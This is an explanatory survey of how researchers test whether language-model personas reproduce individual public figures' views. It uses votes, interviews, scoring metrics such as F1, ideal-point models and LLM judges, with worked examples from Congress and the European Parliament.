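# Testing whether an AI model can represent a particular person, using public figures' recorded views

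## What it means to test a model against one person's recorded views

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. If a user asks for a senator's or film star's opinion on a tax, the model will usually produce one. A persona is a language model that someone has instructed or trained to answer as a given person. To test whether a persona gives the answers the real person would give, a researcher needs some of that person's real answers. Researchers call the answers they treat as correct the ground truth. Private individuals have to supply theirs by answering questions, but for politicians, officials and celebrities, much of it already exists in the public record, which is everything a person has said, written or done that is openly available and attributable to them.

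### The average, the group and the individual

Most developers train their models towards average preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until its responses score well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes how this process loses minority preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns directness, and the 40% get an assistant that does not suit them. Other researchers try to match the opinions of a group, such as Democrats or people over 65. Matching the views of one named person is a narrower goal still.

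All three can differ on a single question. Cerda and Gramlich (2026), in *10 facts about Americans and marijuana*, report a survey of 8,512 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center in January 2026. Overall, 55% wanted marijuana legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% not at all. Among conservative Republicans, the shares were 38%, 43% and 19%. So a model that gives the public's most common answer picks legalisation for both uses, while one that gives conservative Republicans' most common answer picks medical use only.

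Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator and former governor of Nebraska, appears to hold the remaining view. As governor, he told a press conference, "There is no such thing as medical marijuana," according to KMTV's *Gov. Ricketts*. The Hill's *Nebraska governor slams push for marijuana legalization* (2021) reports that he attacked a medical marijuana bill in March of that year, and Marijuana Moment reports that as a senator he opposes moving marijuana to a less restrictive federal category.

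The best-known early test at group level is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built from 15 Pew surveys. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models, read off the probability each model gave to each answer, and compared that spread with the spread among the US public and among 60 demographic groups. To compare two spreads they numbered the answers in order and computed the 1-Wasserstein distance, W: the least amount of shifting that turns one spread into the other, where moving everybody by one answer costs 1. With N possible answers the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score on a question is

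alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means the spreads are identical.

On the marijuana question, where N is 3, the formula gives a score of 0.87 between the US public and conservative Republicans, which looks close. A model that reproduced the conservative Republican split exactly would score 1 against that group. The same model would score only about 0.4 against Ricketts, whose distribution is a single answer, and would give his answer roughly one time in five.

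Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics the models they tested, all long since superseded, agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of some group helped only modestly. Later work has applied the method to newer models and other countries. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 came closest to national opinion, with an average score of 0.86, though every model did much better on some countries than on others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) scores each European survey respondent separately but then averages the scores within groups, so its results still describe groups. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, defend modeling communities rather than individuals because data on any one person are sparse and a model for each person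 is expensive.

### Why anyone wants an individual match

Gârbacea's reason is that a personal assistant should suit its user, but it can do that without resembling them. Someone who writes two-line emails, for example, may still want a full explanation from a chatbot. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that the responses people prefer from an AI may differ from those they would write, and show that training on preferences can make a model's behaviour less human-like.

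A delegate has to resemble the person more closely, because it speaks in that person's place. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained models to stand in for people in a group looking for consensus (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*). Their standard was that the group should reach the outcome it would have reached with the real person present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users (*Habermolt*). Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, which would be unusual if people had written them. Low and colleagues acknowledge that such similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation.

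Another use is forecasting how a particular legislator will vote, which Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tried to do in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. Social scientists would also like stand-ins for survey participants, so that they can try out a study without recruiting anybody.

Studies of AI stand-ins for research participants best show why it is hard to score how well a model matches an individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its answers to new questions with the participant's own. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, answering 6 where the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.833. The personas built from participants'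 answers averaged 0.748, but personas built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The personal data helped only slightly, which the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. Across participants, the correlation between persona and person was 0.20 with the full data and 0.145 with demographics alone. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, when they had models fill in a personality questionnaire from someone's Facebook posts. The models did better on people near the middle of the scale, where a guess that ignores the posts also does well.

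A researcher testing a persona also has less data to compare against than a pollster, who can average over thousands of respondents. The researcher often has only one recorded answer to each question, and the person might answer differently next month. How often people repeat their own answers is called their self-consistency. If a model's answer differs from the one a person gave in March, it may still match what that person would say at another time.

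### From a person to a score

Each test item consists of a person, a question put to the model, the person's recorded answer, and the date of that answer. One item might be Ricketts, Pew's marijuana question, "not legal at all", and March 2021. Even this simple item involves judgement, because Ricketts was attacking a bill at a press conference and the researcher must decide whether his remarks amount to Pew's third option. The date matters because people change their minds and because the model may have already read the answer. Only answers given after the training cut-off, the date when a model's training data ends, can test a forecast.

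The first step in making a test set, a large collection of such items, is to choose people. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 people from Wikipedia's lists and from a language model's suggestions of others likely to have given many interviews. For *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) took three candidates from each of six parties in the 2023 Swiss national elections. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest 50 celebrities who disagree over matters such as politics and diet. The choice affects how hard the test is, since two people with opposing views are easier to tell apart than two members of the same party.

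The next step is to collect the record. Li and colleagues gathered interview transcripts. Their annotators checked whether each of about 32,000 was a real conversation with the right person, and kept 23,536. The Swiss record needed far less cleaning, because the candidates had filled in a questionnaire for smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates.

Berdoz and colleagues could easily turn the record into questions because they only had to reduce four possible answers to two, so that "rather no" became "no". Li and colleagues had a language model label the speakers, split the talk into questions and answers, and tidy up the hesitations, which produced 671,424 question-answer pairs.

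Researchers then hold out some answers, which they keep from the model and use only for scoring. Li and colleagues held out the most recent 20% of each person's transcripts, which tests whether earlier interviews predict later ones. Berdoz and colleagues held out one question from each of 12 topics and trained on the other 48. All 60 answers come from the same questionnaire, so their test shows whether a candidate's views on some questions predict their views on others, but it does not measure change over time.

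A researcher can query the model with only a person's name and a question. Grounding means also giving the model material from the person's record to answer from, beyond what it learned in training. Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia biographies and up to 1,000 of the person's earlier answers. Berdoz and colleagues instead trained a separate copy of the model for each candidate and never gave it the name, so each copy had to rely on the pattern of answers, without a name to prompt recall of the politician.

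Yes-or-no answers are simple to score, but scoring free text requires deciding whether two paragraphs express the same view. Li and colleagues had three language models rate this similarity from 1 to 5. The same set of answers, from a model given only the person's name, averaged 3.27 with GPT-4o as the judge, 2.60 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.21 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such ratings can be used to rank two methods under one judge, but they mean very little as absolute grades.

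### What the score is about

A test can measure how well a model matches what a person says in public, does, or privately values. These can differ. A senator might denounce a bill on television, vote for it because party leaders insist, and not care much about it either way. A persona that matches the senator's speech would then get the vote wrong, and which answer counts as correct depends on the purpose of the test. The public record includes speeches and votes, but private values have to be inferred from them, and how reliable that inference is remains disputed.

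Tests of AI representatives mostly rely on people's stated views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on an old distinction in political theory between a delegate, who votes as the people it represents would vote, and a trustee, who does what it judges best for them, even against their stated wishes. Survey answers can show that a delegate voted correctly, but not that a trustee did, because a trustee may have had good reason to depart from them.

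### Accuracy, F1 and baselines

For questions with fixed options, accuracy is the share of answers the model gets right. It is misleading when one answer dominates. In Kreutner and colleagues' European Parliament data, roughly 77% of votes were for, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. A rule that always answers "for" would be about 77% accurate on these votes without using any information about individual members.

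Precision and recall look at one answer at a time. For "against", precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual votes against that the model caught. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the possible answers, weighting each by how often that answer actually occurs. Macro-F1 averages them equally, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

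The always-"for" rule has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on "for", so its F1 for that answer is 1.54 / 1.77, or 0.87. The rule never predicts the other two answers, so their F1 is zero by convention. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. For comparison, an invented model tested on 100 votes correctly identifies 70 of the 77 "for" votes and 10 of the 17 "against" votes, misses all six abstentions, and answers "for" 81 times in total.

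| Measure | Always "for" | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| F1 on "for" | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| F1 on "against" | 0 | 0.56 |
| F1 on abstentions | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The model's accuracy is only three points higher than the rule's, although the model identifies most cases of opposition and the rule identifies none. The F1 measures give more weight to that difference, macro-F1 most of all.

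The always-"for" rule is a baseline, a simple rule whose score a useful model must beat. The hardest baseline to beat depends on the measure. On the Swiss yes-or-no questions, Berdoz and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 37% for always giving the most common answer and 50% for guessing at random; their best trained model reached 71%. Both baselines are undemanding for a test of individuals. In a parliament, the more demanding comparison is the party-line rule, which predicts that every member votes as their party does, because a model can beat "always for" if it has information about the parties but none about their members.

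### Why researchers turn to public figures

Politicians' recorded answers are plentiful and free to collect, most are dated, and anyone can check them against the source. Li and colleagues had an average of 11.5 hours of interviews for each of their 1,000 people without taking up any of those people's time, whereas each participant behind Peng and colleagues' personas spent nearly two and a half hours on questionnaires. The use of these convenient records has led to four disputes. First, a model may score well on a famous person by using the person's party or recalling the answer, so critics question whether a high score shows knowledge of the individual. Second, public figures have reasons to say things they do not believe, so the record may not show their private values. Third, models are trained on far more text about celebrities than about anyone else, so results on the famous may not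 hold for other people. Fourth, hardly anyone in these test sets agreed to be included, which leaves open whether researchers may simulate people without their consent.

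## The case for votes as the standard

In a roll-call vote, a legislature records each member's choice by name. Researchers who use these votes as ground truth regard them as the firmest evidence of where a politician stands. A vote can change the law, and a member who casts an unpopular one may have to defend it at the next election, while an answer to an interviewer is not binding. Members also cannot choose the questions they face. A senator can refuse to discuss abortion with a reporter, but when an abortion bill reaches the floor, the senator has to vote for or against it, or visibly do neither.

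Votes are also easy to compare. Hundreds of members answer the same question on the same day, so wording cannot explain why two of them answer differently. Each vote comes with a name and a date and allows only two or three answers, so scoring it does not require the judgement needed to turn Ricketts's press conference into a survey answer.

The voting record has gaps. The European Parliament publishes individual choices only for roll-call votes, which are one of several ways it votes. Some datasets record votes only by party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' votes with those of 15 Dutch parties on 2,701 motions and nine Norwegian parties on 10,584. This comparison cannot show whether a model matches any one politician.

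### The ideal-point model

Political scientists were estimating politicians' positions from roll-call votes long before language models existed. Most use some version of the ideal-point model. Poole and Rosenthal's *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (1983) developed one for the US Senate, and Clinton, Jackman and Rivers's *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (2004) gave it the form described here.

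The model places each legislator on a line, which usually turns out to run from left to right. The legislator's place on it is their ideal point, the policy they would most like to have. Each vote offers a choice between two other points on the line: the policy that follows if the bill passes and the policy that follows if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for whichever is nearer, with some randomness. The probability of a yes vote is

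P(yes) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(Y − N) / σ and α = (Y² − N²) / σ

- x is the legislator's ideal point.
- Y is the position of the policy that a yes vote supports, and N the position of the policy that a no vote supports.
- σ measures the randomness. The larger it is, the less a legislator's position determines the vote.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.
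- β shows which side of the line the bill appeals to and how sharply it divides the two sides. Together with α it fixes the point at which a legislator is equally likely to vote either way, α / β, which is halfway between Y and N.

The formula follows from assuming that a legislator's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from their ideal point. The advantage of yes over no is then (x − N)² − (x − Y)², which simplifies to 2(Y − N)x − (Y² − N²). Dividing by σ gives βx − α.

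The line has no natural units, so the researcher has to fix the scale. Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Ted Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. Suppose σ is 1 and the Senate votes on a spending bill that would move policy from 0.2 to −0.6. Then β is −1.6 and α is 0.32. For Kennedy, βx − α is 1.6 − 0.32 = 1.28, which gives a 90% chance of a yes vote. For Helms, it is −1.6 − 0.32 = −1.92, which gives 3%. A senator at −0.2, halfway between the two policies, has a 50% chance. If σ were 2, Kennedy's chance would fall to 74% and Helms's would rise to 17%.

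The researcher knows only the votes and has to estimate everything else from them. For 100 senators and 534 votes, there are 1,168 unknowns, one position per senator and two numbers per vote. Poole and Rosenthal's program searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It keeps the senators' positions fixed while it estimates the numbers for each vote, then keeps those numbers fixed while it estimates the positions, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Clinton and colleagues use repeated simulation, which also shows how uncertain each estimate is. They point out that examiners use the same mathematics to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers.

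The model is simple but fits very well. When Clinton and colleagues applied it to 444,326 individual decisions in the 106th House of Representatives, which first met in 1999, it classified 89.9% of them correctly using a single number for each member, even though they had left out unanimous votes. Any language model meant to represent members of Congress should be judged with that figure in mind. The figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts new votes, though, because the same votes were used to estimate the members' positions.

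A model can also fit well on average but not fit a particular person at all. Poole and Rosenthal calculated the typical probability that their model gave to the votes each senator actually cast. Guessing by coin toss would give 0.50. The figure for William Proxmire of Wisconsin was about 0.40 in each of the three years they studied, and no other senator's was below 0.50. Kennedy and Helms were easy to predict but hard to place. In 412 votes, Kennedy took the conservative side only 28 times and Helms the liberal side only 25 times. A senator who nearly always votes with the left could be slightly or very far to the left of everyone else.

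### What a vote reveals

The model assumes sincere voting, in which members vote for the outcome they prefer rather than tactically. Poole and Rosenthal gave two reasons to expect this. Votes are public, so a member who votes against constituents' interests today for a later gain will find that vote hard to explain. And legislative agendas are so uncertain that a colleague's promise of a vote in return is worth little.

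Neither reason rules out a protest vote, in which a member of the majority votes against a bill they prefer to current law. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (2026) finds that such votes distort the standard estimates of members' ideology. Those estimates place the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats, as relatively moderate because some of its members' no votes matched Republicans' votes. A version of the model that allows for protest voting places them as the most liberal members of Congress. So a persona could correctly predict every vote a Squad member cast and still give entirely the wrong reasons.

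Estimated positions can also shift with a politician's job. In May 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues compared 148 votes from before the switch with 349 from after it. Jeffords moved left, as expected, but Tom Daschle, who had become majority leader, moved from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. Clinton and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single Congress, and they warn that party pressure in general can make members look further apart than they are. The date of a vote therefore matters when testing a persona, even when nothing suggests that the person's beliefs have changed.

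The basic model also cannot forecast votes on a bill that nobody has voted on yet, because it estimates the bill's α and β from the votes on it. Later versions estimate these values from the bill's text. A language model can also read the text, and may already have some information about the member.

### Simulating the House of Representatives

The best-known attempt to use a language model this way is Political Actor Agent, a system that Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, tested on 432 members of the US House. It trains no model of its own. For each member it builds a profile to put in the prompt, containing:

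- personal details such as party, committees, education and birthplace;
- facts about the district, such as its population and median family income;
- bills the member has sponsored or cosponsored;
- 20 of the member's past votes, sampled at random.

The model then considers the bill from three points of view, with the member acting as a trustee, as the constituents' delegate or as a follower of party leaders. It weighs the three and chooses to vote for the bill, vote against it or abstain.

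The method first predicts the votes of leading figures: the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee behind the bill, and members of any caucus with an interest in it. It then adds these predictions to the prompt for everyone else. Because it uses predicted votes, it does not require anyone's actual vote on the bill.

Li, Gong and Jiang sorted votes from the 117th and 118th Congresses by date. They used earlier votes for training or for the profiles and tested on later ones, and did this with three different splits. The table shows the accuracy of their system with two language models, and of two other methods. One is UPPAM, the most accurate of the earlier methods, which learns from legislators' social networks and posts. The other is an ideal-point model that reads the text of bills.

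| Share of votes used for training | With GPT-4o-mini | With Llama 3 70B | UPPAM | Ideal-point model with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 91.3% | 85.7% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 86.1% |

The headline result, 92.1% against 91.7%, is a very small improvement. The system has a much clearer advantage when data are scarce, leading UPPAM by 5.3 points with 20% of the votes. This makes sense because it uses only 20 votes per member, so it loses little when the rest are unavailable. Li, Gong and Jiang suggest that it would suit newly elected members, but they shortened every member's record and did not test newcomers separately. The advantage also depends on the language model. With Llama 3, the same design was less accurate than UPPAM in all three tests.

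When Li, Gong and Jiang put every available vote into the profile, accuracy fell as the record grew, perhaps because the long list drew attention away from everything else. Each of the three stages seems to improve accuracy. In the 20% test, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 78.6% without the profile, to 80.1% without the three points of view and to 80.7% without the step that predicts leaders first.

Two things make the result harder to interpret. First, macro-F1 was 93.0% in the 60% test, slightly higher than accuracy. That normally means a model does at least as well on rare answers as on common ones, which would be impressive for abstentions, but the published tables do not give separate scores for each answer. Second, the Wikipedia pages behind the profiles date from March 2024, probably later than many of the test votes, and the language models' training data may have included information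 about some of those votes. Li, Gong and Jiang did check for simple recall by swapping the names of members with opposing views, which lowered accuracy by less than two points.

They also present the model's explanations as an advantage over older methods, which output only a number. In their example, the model correctly predicts that a Republican will support a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps, citing respect for the armed forces, military families in the district and support from party leaders. These reasons are plausible, but the record contains only the vote, so accurate predictions are no evidence that the member voted for those reasons.

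### Simulating the European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues studied the European Parliament, where party is a less simple guide to how members vote. Members belong to national parties, most of which sit in one of several European groups, and a party and its group can want different things. The researchers began with the 47 most important roll-call votes of 2024, which they defined as those with their own press release and their own debate. The votes covered subjects from artificial intelligence to driving licences. This definition excluded the package of laws on migration and asylum, because those laws shared one debate.

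The 710 members in the data cast 27,770 of a possible 33,370 votes. The Parliament does not record why a member did not vote, and the reason may be illness or another engagement, so the researchers predicted only votes for, votes against and formal abstentions.

They then had to describe each proposal to the model. The full legal texts were too long for the models they were using, and official summaries tended to mention only the benefits, so they used the speeches that each group's representative gives before a vote. They removed the names of politicians, parties and groups, and shuffled the speeches so that the order would not reveal which group each came from.

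A typical persona consisted of the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. Some versions used a summary of the member's Wikipedia page instead. The model had to answer as that member, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning, and the researchers ran every prompt three times. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024. They chose Llama because its stated training cut-off came before the first of the 47 votes, which was held on 16 January 2024. At least for Llama, this test should therefore be a genuine forecast, unlike many tests on Congress.

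The best result was a weighted F1 of 0.793, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the short persona and written reasoning, compared with 0.666 for always answering "for". The larger Qwen model scored 0.789 and the small Llama 0.728. Longer Wikipedia personas helped some of the smaller models but not the larger ones.

Kreutner and colleagues also tried a tougher baseline. They trained BERT, a much older and smaller language model, to judge whether a speech was favourable, then applied its judgement of each group's speech to all of that group's members, which scored 0.762. This baseline had an advantage over the personas because it used information about which group each speech came from. But it treats everyone in a group as identical, so the personas' lead of 0.03 is small given that they simulate 710 people individually.

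### Where the predictions went wrong

The overall score conceals large differences between groups. The table shows weighted F1 for each, ordered roughly from left to right.

| Group | Always "for" | BERT on group speeches | Llama 3.1 70B personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
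| Renew Europe (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |
| Members outside any group | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.596 |

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the centre-left and liberals best and the political edges worst. The scores support this, but the model improved most on a baseline of always answering "for" in the groups it predicted worst. That baseline scores 0.909 for the Socialists and Democrats, which implies that they voted in favour about 94% of the time and left almost no room for improvement. For Renew, the personas did no better than the baseline. The far-right group voted in favour only about 30% of the time, and there the personas beat the baseline by almost 0.4.

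The model still made serious mistakes about the Left and the Conservatives and Reformists. It predicted that the Left would support more proposals on Ukraine and on digital services that collect citizens' data than it did, and that the Conservatives and Reformists would support more environmental laws than they did. In these cases it often got the whole group's position wrong, while its mistakes about centrist groups were more often about individual members who voted differently from their group.

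No model predicted abstentions well. The best Llama setup almost never predicted one. The best Qwen setup predicted more, but only 13% of its predicted abstentions were correct, and it found fewer than 10% of the real ones. Kreutner and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Only about 1% of the speeches were neutral, so the prompt contained few arguments for abstaining. Most abstentions came from groups that are usually in opposition and, unlike groups trying to hold a majority together, don't have to take sides. Real members may also abstain to avoid choosing between a national party that controls their re-election and a European group that controls their advancement, but a simulated member has no career at stake.

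The models also voted in favour too often. Without any persona, the larger Llama and Qwen models both supported 43 of the 47 proposals. The speeches might have caused this, since Llama classified 67% of them as favourable and 32% as opposed. To find out, the researchers had Llama rewrite each speech to argue the opposite side with the same information. Three volunteers checked one speech for each proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 had switched sides.

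Reversing every argument in the speeches lowered the larger Llama's score by only about 0.02, from 0.772 to 0.753. Neither test used written reasoning. The headline figure is 0.04 above the reversed score, but it did use written reasoning, so the two are not directly comparable. With the reversed speeches, the excess of "for" votes changed to a slight excess of "against" votes.

Personas from the centre and centre-left hardly changed their votes, while those from the far left and far right changed theirs often. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily swayed when it plays someone who disagrees with its own default position. They acknowledge that the rewritten speeches may have differed in length and style as well as in stance. If they are right, though, being easily swayed is a serious weakness in a stand-in for a politician, because a real far-right member is unlikely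 to abandon a position after hearing the other side's speeches.

### Newer models and other votes

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either study with current models. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates negotiations between parties, still cites Political Actor Agent's 91.8% accuracy when discussing earlier work on individual legislators. It also notes that Political Actor Agent predicts separate votes and leaves out the bargaining that leads to them. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted votes from members' tweets with 87% average accuracy, but they used the small version of Llama 3.

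*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) linked about 22,000 speeches to 969 votes in the European Parliament. Its test set excluded abstentions and had equal numbers of votes for and against, so always answering "for" would score only 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.1%. Predicting that each member voted with the majority of their political group scored higher, at 88.3%, but this requires knowing how the group voted.

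Balancing the test changed which groups looked hard to predict. GPT-4o was correct about 86% of the time for the far-right group, almost as often as for the liberals, but only 66% of the time for the Greens. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches may be more uniform and direct. Whatever the explanation, the poor far-right scores in the earlier study do not seem to reflect a fixed limit on what language models can predict.

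But the two tests measure different abilities. Yang and colleagues gave the model the member's own speech on the subject without naming the speaker. When they removed the speech and left only the topic and the member's gender, GPT-4o's score fell to 50.4% and it answered "for" nearly every time. So the model was mostly inferring the vote from a speech that often revealed it. Even with the speech, it could mistake tone for position. When one speaker called the implementation of a policy disappointing and slow but supported the proposal, GPT-4o predicted a vote against. It also took a sarcastic remark that the European Commission never makes mistakes as sincere praise.

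The most recent test concerns judges, whose decisions political scientists analyse with the same ideal-point model. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models did surprisingly well on some aspects of the decisions, but Stillwell and Harrington argue that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. The older models tested in Europe had made the opposite error, predicting too much agreement. In both settings the models tended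 to miss the votes that departed from the usual pattern, which reveal the most about an individual.

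## The case for interviews, speeches and posts as the standard

A roll-call vote shows which side a politician took but not why, and only on questions that reached the floor. Researchers who use people's words as ground truth argue that words fill both gaps. A senator may talk about a war or a court ruling for years without voting on it. Speeches and interviews usually give reasons, which a researcher can compare with the persona's. Words are also available for people who have no voting record, such as a film star who may have given dozens of long interviews.

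People who vote the same way can still differ in what they say. Helm and Dassori (2026) point out in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* that the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets eight times a year and that its members rarely dissent. A persona that always voted with the majority would therefore score very well without any information about individual members. Members differ more in their speeches. Hawks worry most about inflation and tend to favour higher rates, while doves worry most about unemployment and tend to favour lower ones.

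But words are much less tidy evidence than votes. Interview guests can dodge questions, and two people rarely answer the same question.

### Interviews with 1,000 public figures

The largest test of this kind is InterviewSim, Li and colleagues' collection of interviews. Its 1,000 people come from eight fields, the largest of which is film and television (23%), so most of them probably have no voting record.

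About 61% of the answers concern the person's life story or career, and 28% concern motivations and values. Another 7% describe psychological traits, such as how the person handles stress, and 4% cover social identity, which includes education, religion and political leaning. The values category holds roughly 186,000 answers, but its typical questions ask what motivates someone or how they define success. These interviews cover much that a voting record leaves out, but they are a poor source for opinions on policy, such as a film star's view of a tax.

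For the main comparison, Li and colleagues chose 100 people with especially long records and put 30,355 questions from their most recent interviews to GPT-4.1. The model always answered as the named person. Only the supporting material in the prompt changed:

- nothing beyond the name;
- a short Wikipedia profile or a longer extract from the article;
- 100, 500 or 1,000 of the person's earlier answers, in date order;
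- the 100 earlier answers most relevant to the new question;
- a hybrid of 50 relevant answers and 50 recent ones.

To find relevant answers, the system converted every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picked the earlier questions whose embeddings were closest to the new question's.

### Four ways to score an answer

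The first measure, content similarity, is the 1-to-5 rating of how well the persona's answer matches the real one. A 5 means both express the same core ideas, a 3 means they overlap but the persona misses something important, and a 1 means the persona contradicts the real answer or misses the point. The judge is a language model instructed to ignore differences in wording.

The second measure tests for contradictions. A model summarises the facts, beliefs and experiences in the person's held-out interviews. The judge then decides whether the summary supports each of the persona's answers, contradicts it or does neither.

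contradiction ratio = answers labelled as contradictions / all answers

The third compares personalities. The judge reads all the person's held-out answers and rates the person as low (1), neutral (2) or high (3) on each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It does the same for the persona.

personality similarity = 1 − (sum of the five differences) / 10

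The largest possible sum is 10, so a persona that is one step off on one trait and two steps off on another scores 0.7. The measure is lenient, because a persona rated neutral on every trait scores at least 0.5. When Li and colleagues compared real people's earlier interviews with their later ones, the average score was 0.894, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

The last measure is a multiple-choice quiz. A model reduces an interview answer to one fact and writes wrong options, including the opposite of the truth and a near miss. One such fact is whether the director Jon Chu tested two actors together before casting them. Li and colleagues report accuracy and a reward, which is +1 for a correct choice, −1 for the opposite of the truth and −0.5 for any other mistake. The quiz can be scored without a judge, but it mostly tests biographical knowledge.

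The table shows content similarity and the contradiction ratio under each of the three judges.

| Material in the prompt | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Similarity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contradictions, GPT-4o | Contradictions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.21 | 7.1% | 16.3% | 19.9% |
| Wikipedia profile | 3.31 | 2.62 | 2.17 | 6.3% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
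| 100 answers in date order | 3.24 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 6.1% | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| 1,000 answers in date order | 3.34 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 5.7% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| 100 relevant answers | 3.52 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 6.3% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| Hybrid | 3.54 | 2.97 | 2.58 | 5.8% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

A person's own words help more than a biography does, and choosing relevant ones also helps. Under GPT-4o, ten relevant answers scored 3.46, while 100 random ones scored 3.38. A long history is better for avoiding contradictions and for the quiz, where 1,000 answers in date order raised accuracy to 89.3%, the highest of any method.

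Part of the benefit comes from people repeating themselves. Li and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by how closely each resembled one the person had answered before. Relevant answers improved similarity roughly three to five times as much in the most familiar group as in the most novel one. Relevant answers still helped with novel questions, but a test with many familiar questions partly measures how well the system finds an old answer.

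Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on each person's interviews. The trained models scored higher on personality similarity than the same model shown 100 earlier answers (77.8% versus 74.8%), but they also produced more contradictions (16.6% versus 13.8%). They seem to have learned how people talk better than what they say.

### How far the judges disagree

The gap between 3.27 and 2.21 for the same answers matters because the choice of judge also changes which methods appear to work. A difference in strictness alone would matter little. Adding 100 answers in date order gave slightly lower similarity than the name alone under GPT-4o, but clearly helped under the other two judges. The disagreement is worse for personality. As the record grew from 100 answers to 1,000, personality similarity fell from 82.4% to 69.8% under Gemini but barely moved under GPT-4o, from 74.8%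 to 75.6%. A researcher who used only Gemini would conclude that a long record makes a persona much less like the person, a problem that GPT-4o's scores don't show.

GPT-4o, the most generous judge on similarity and contradictions, comes from the same developer as GPT-4.1, which wrote the answers. That might explain some of its generosity, but it is hard to tell because only one model wrote the answers in the main test.

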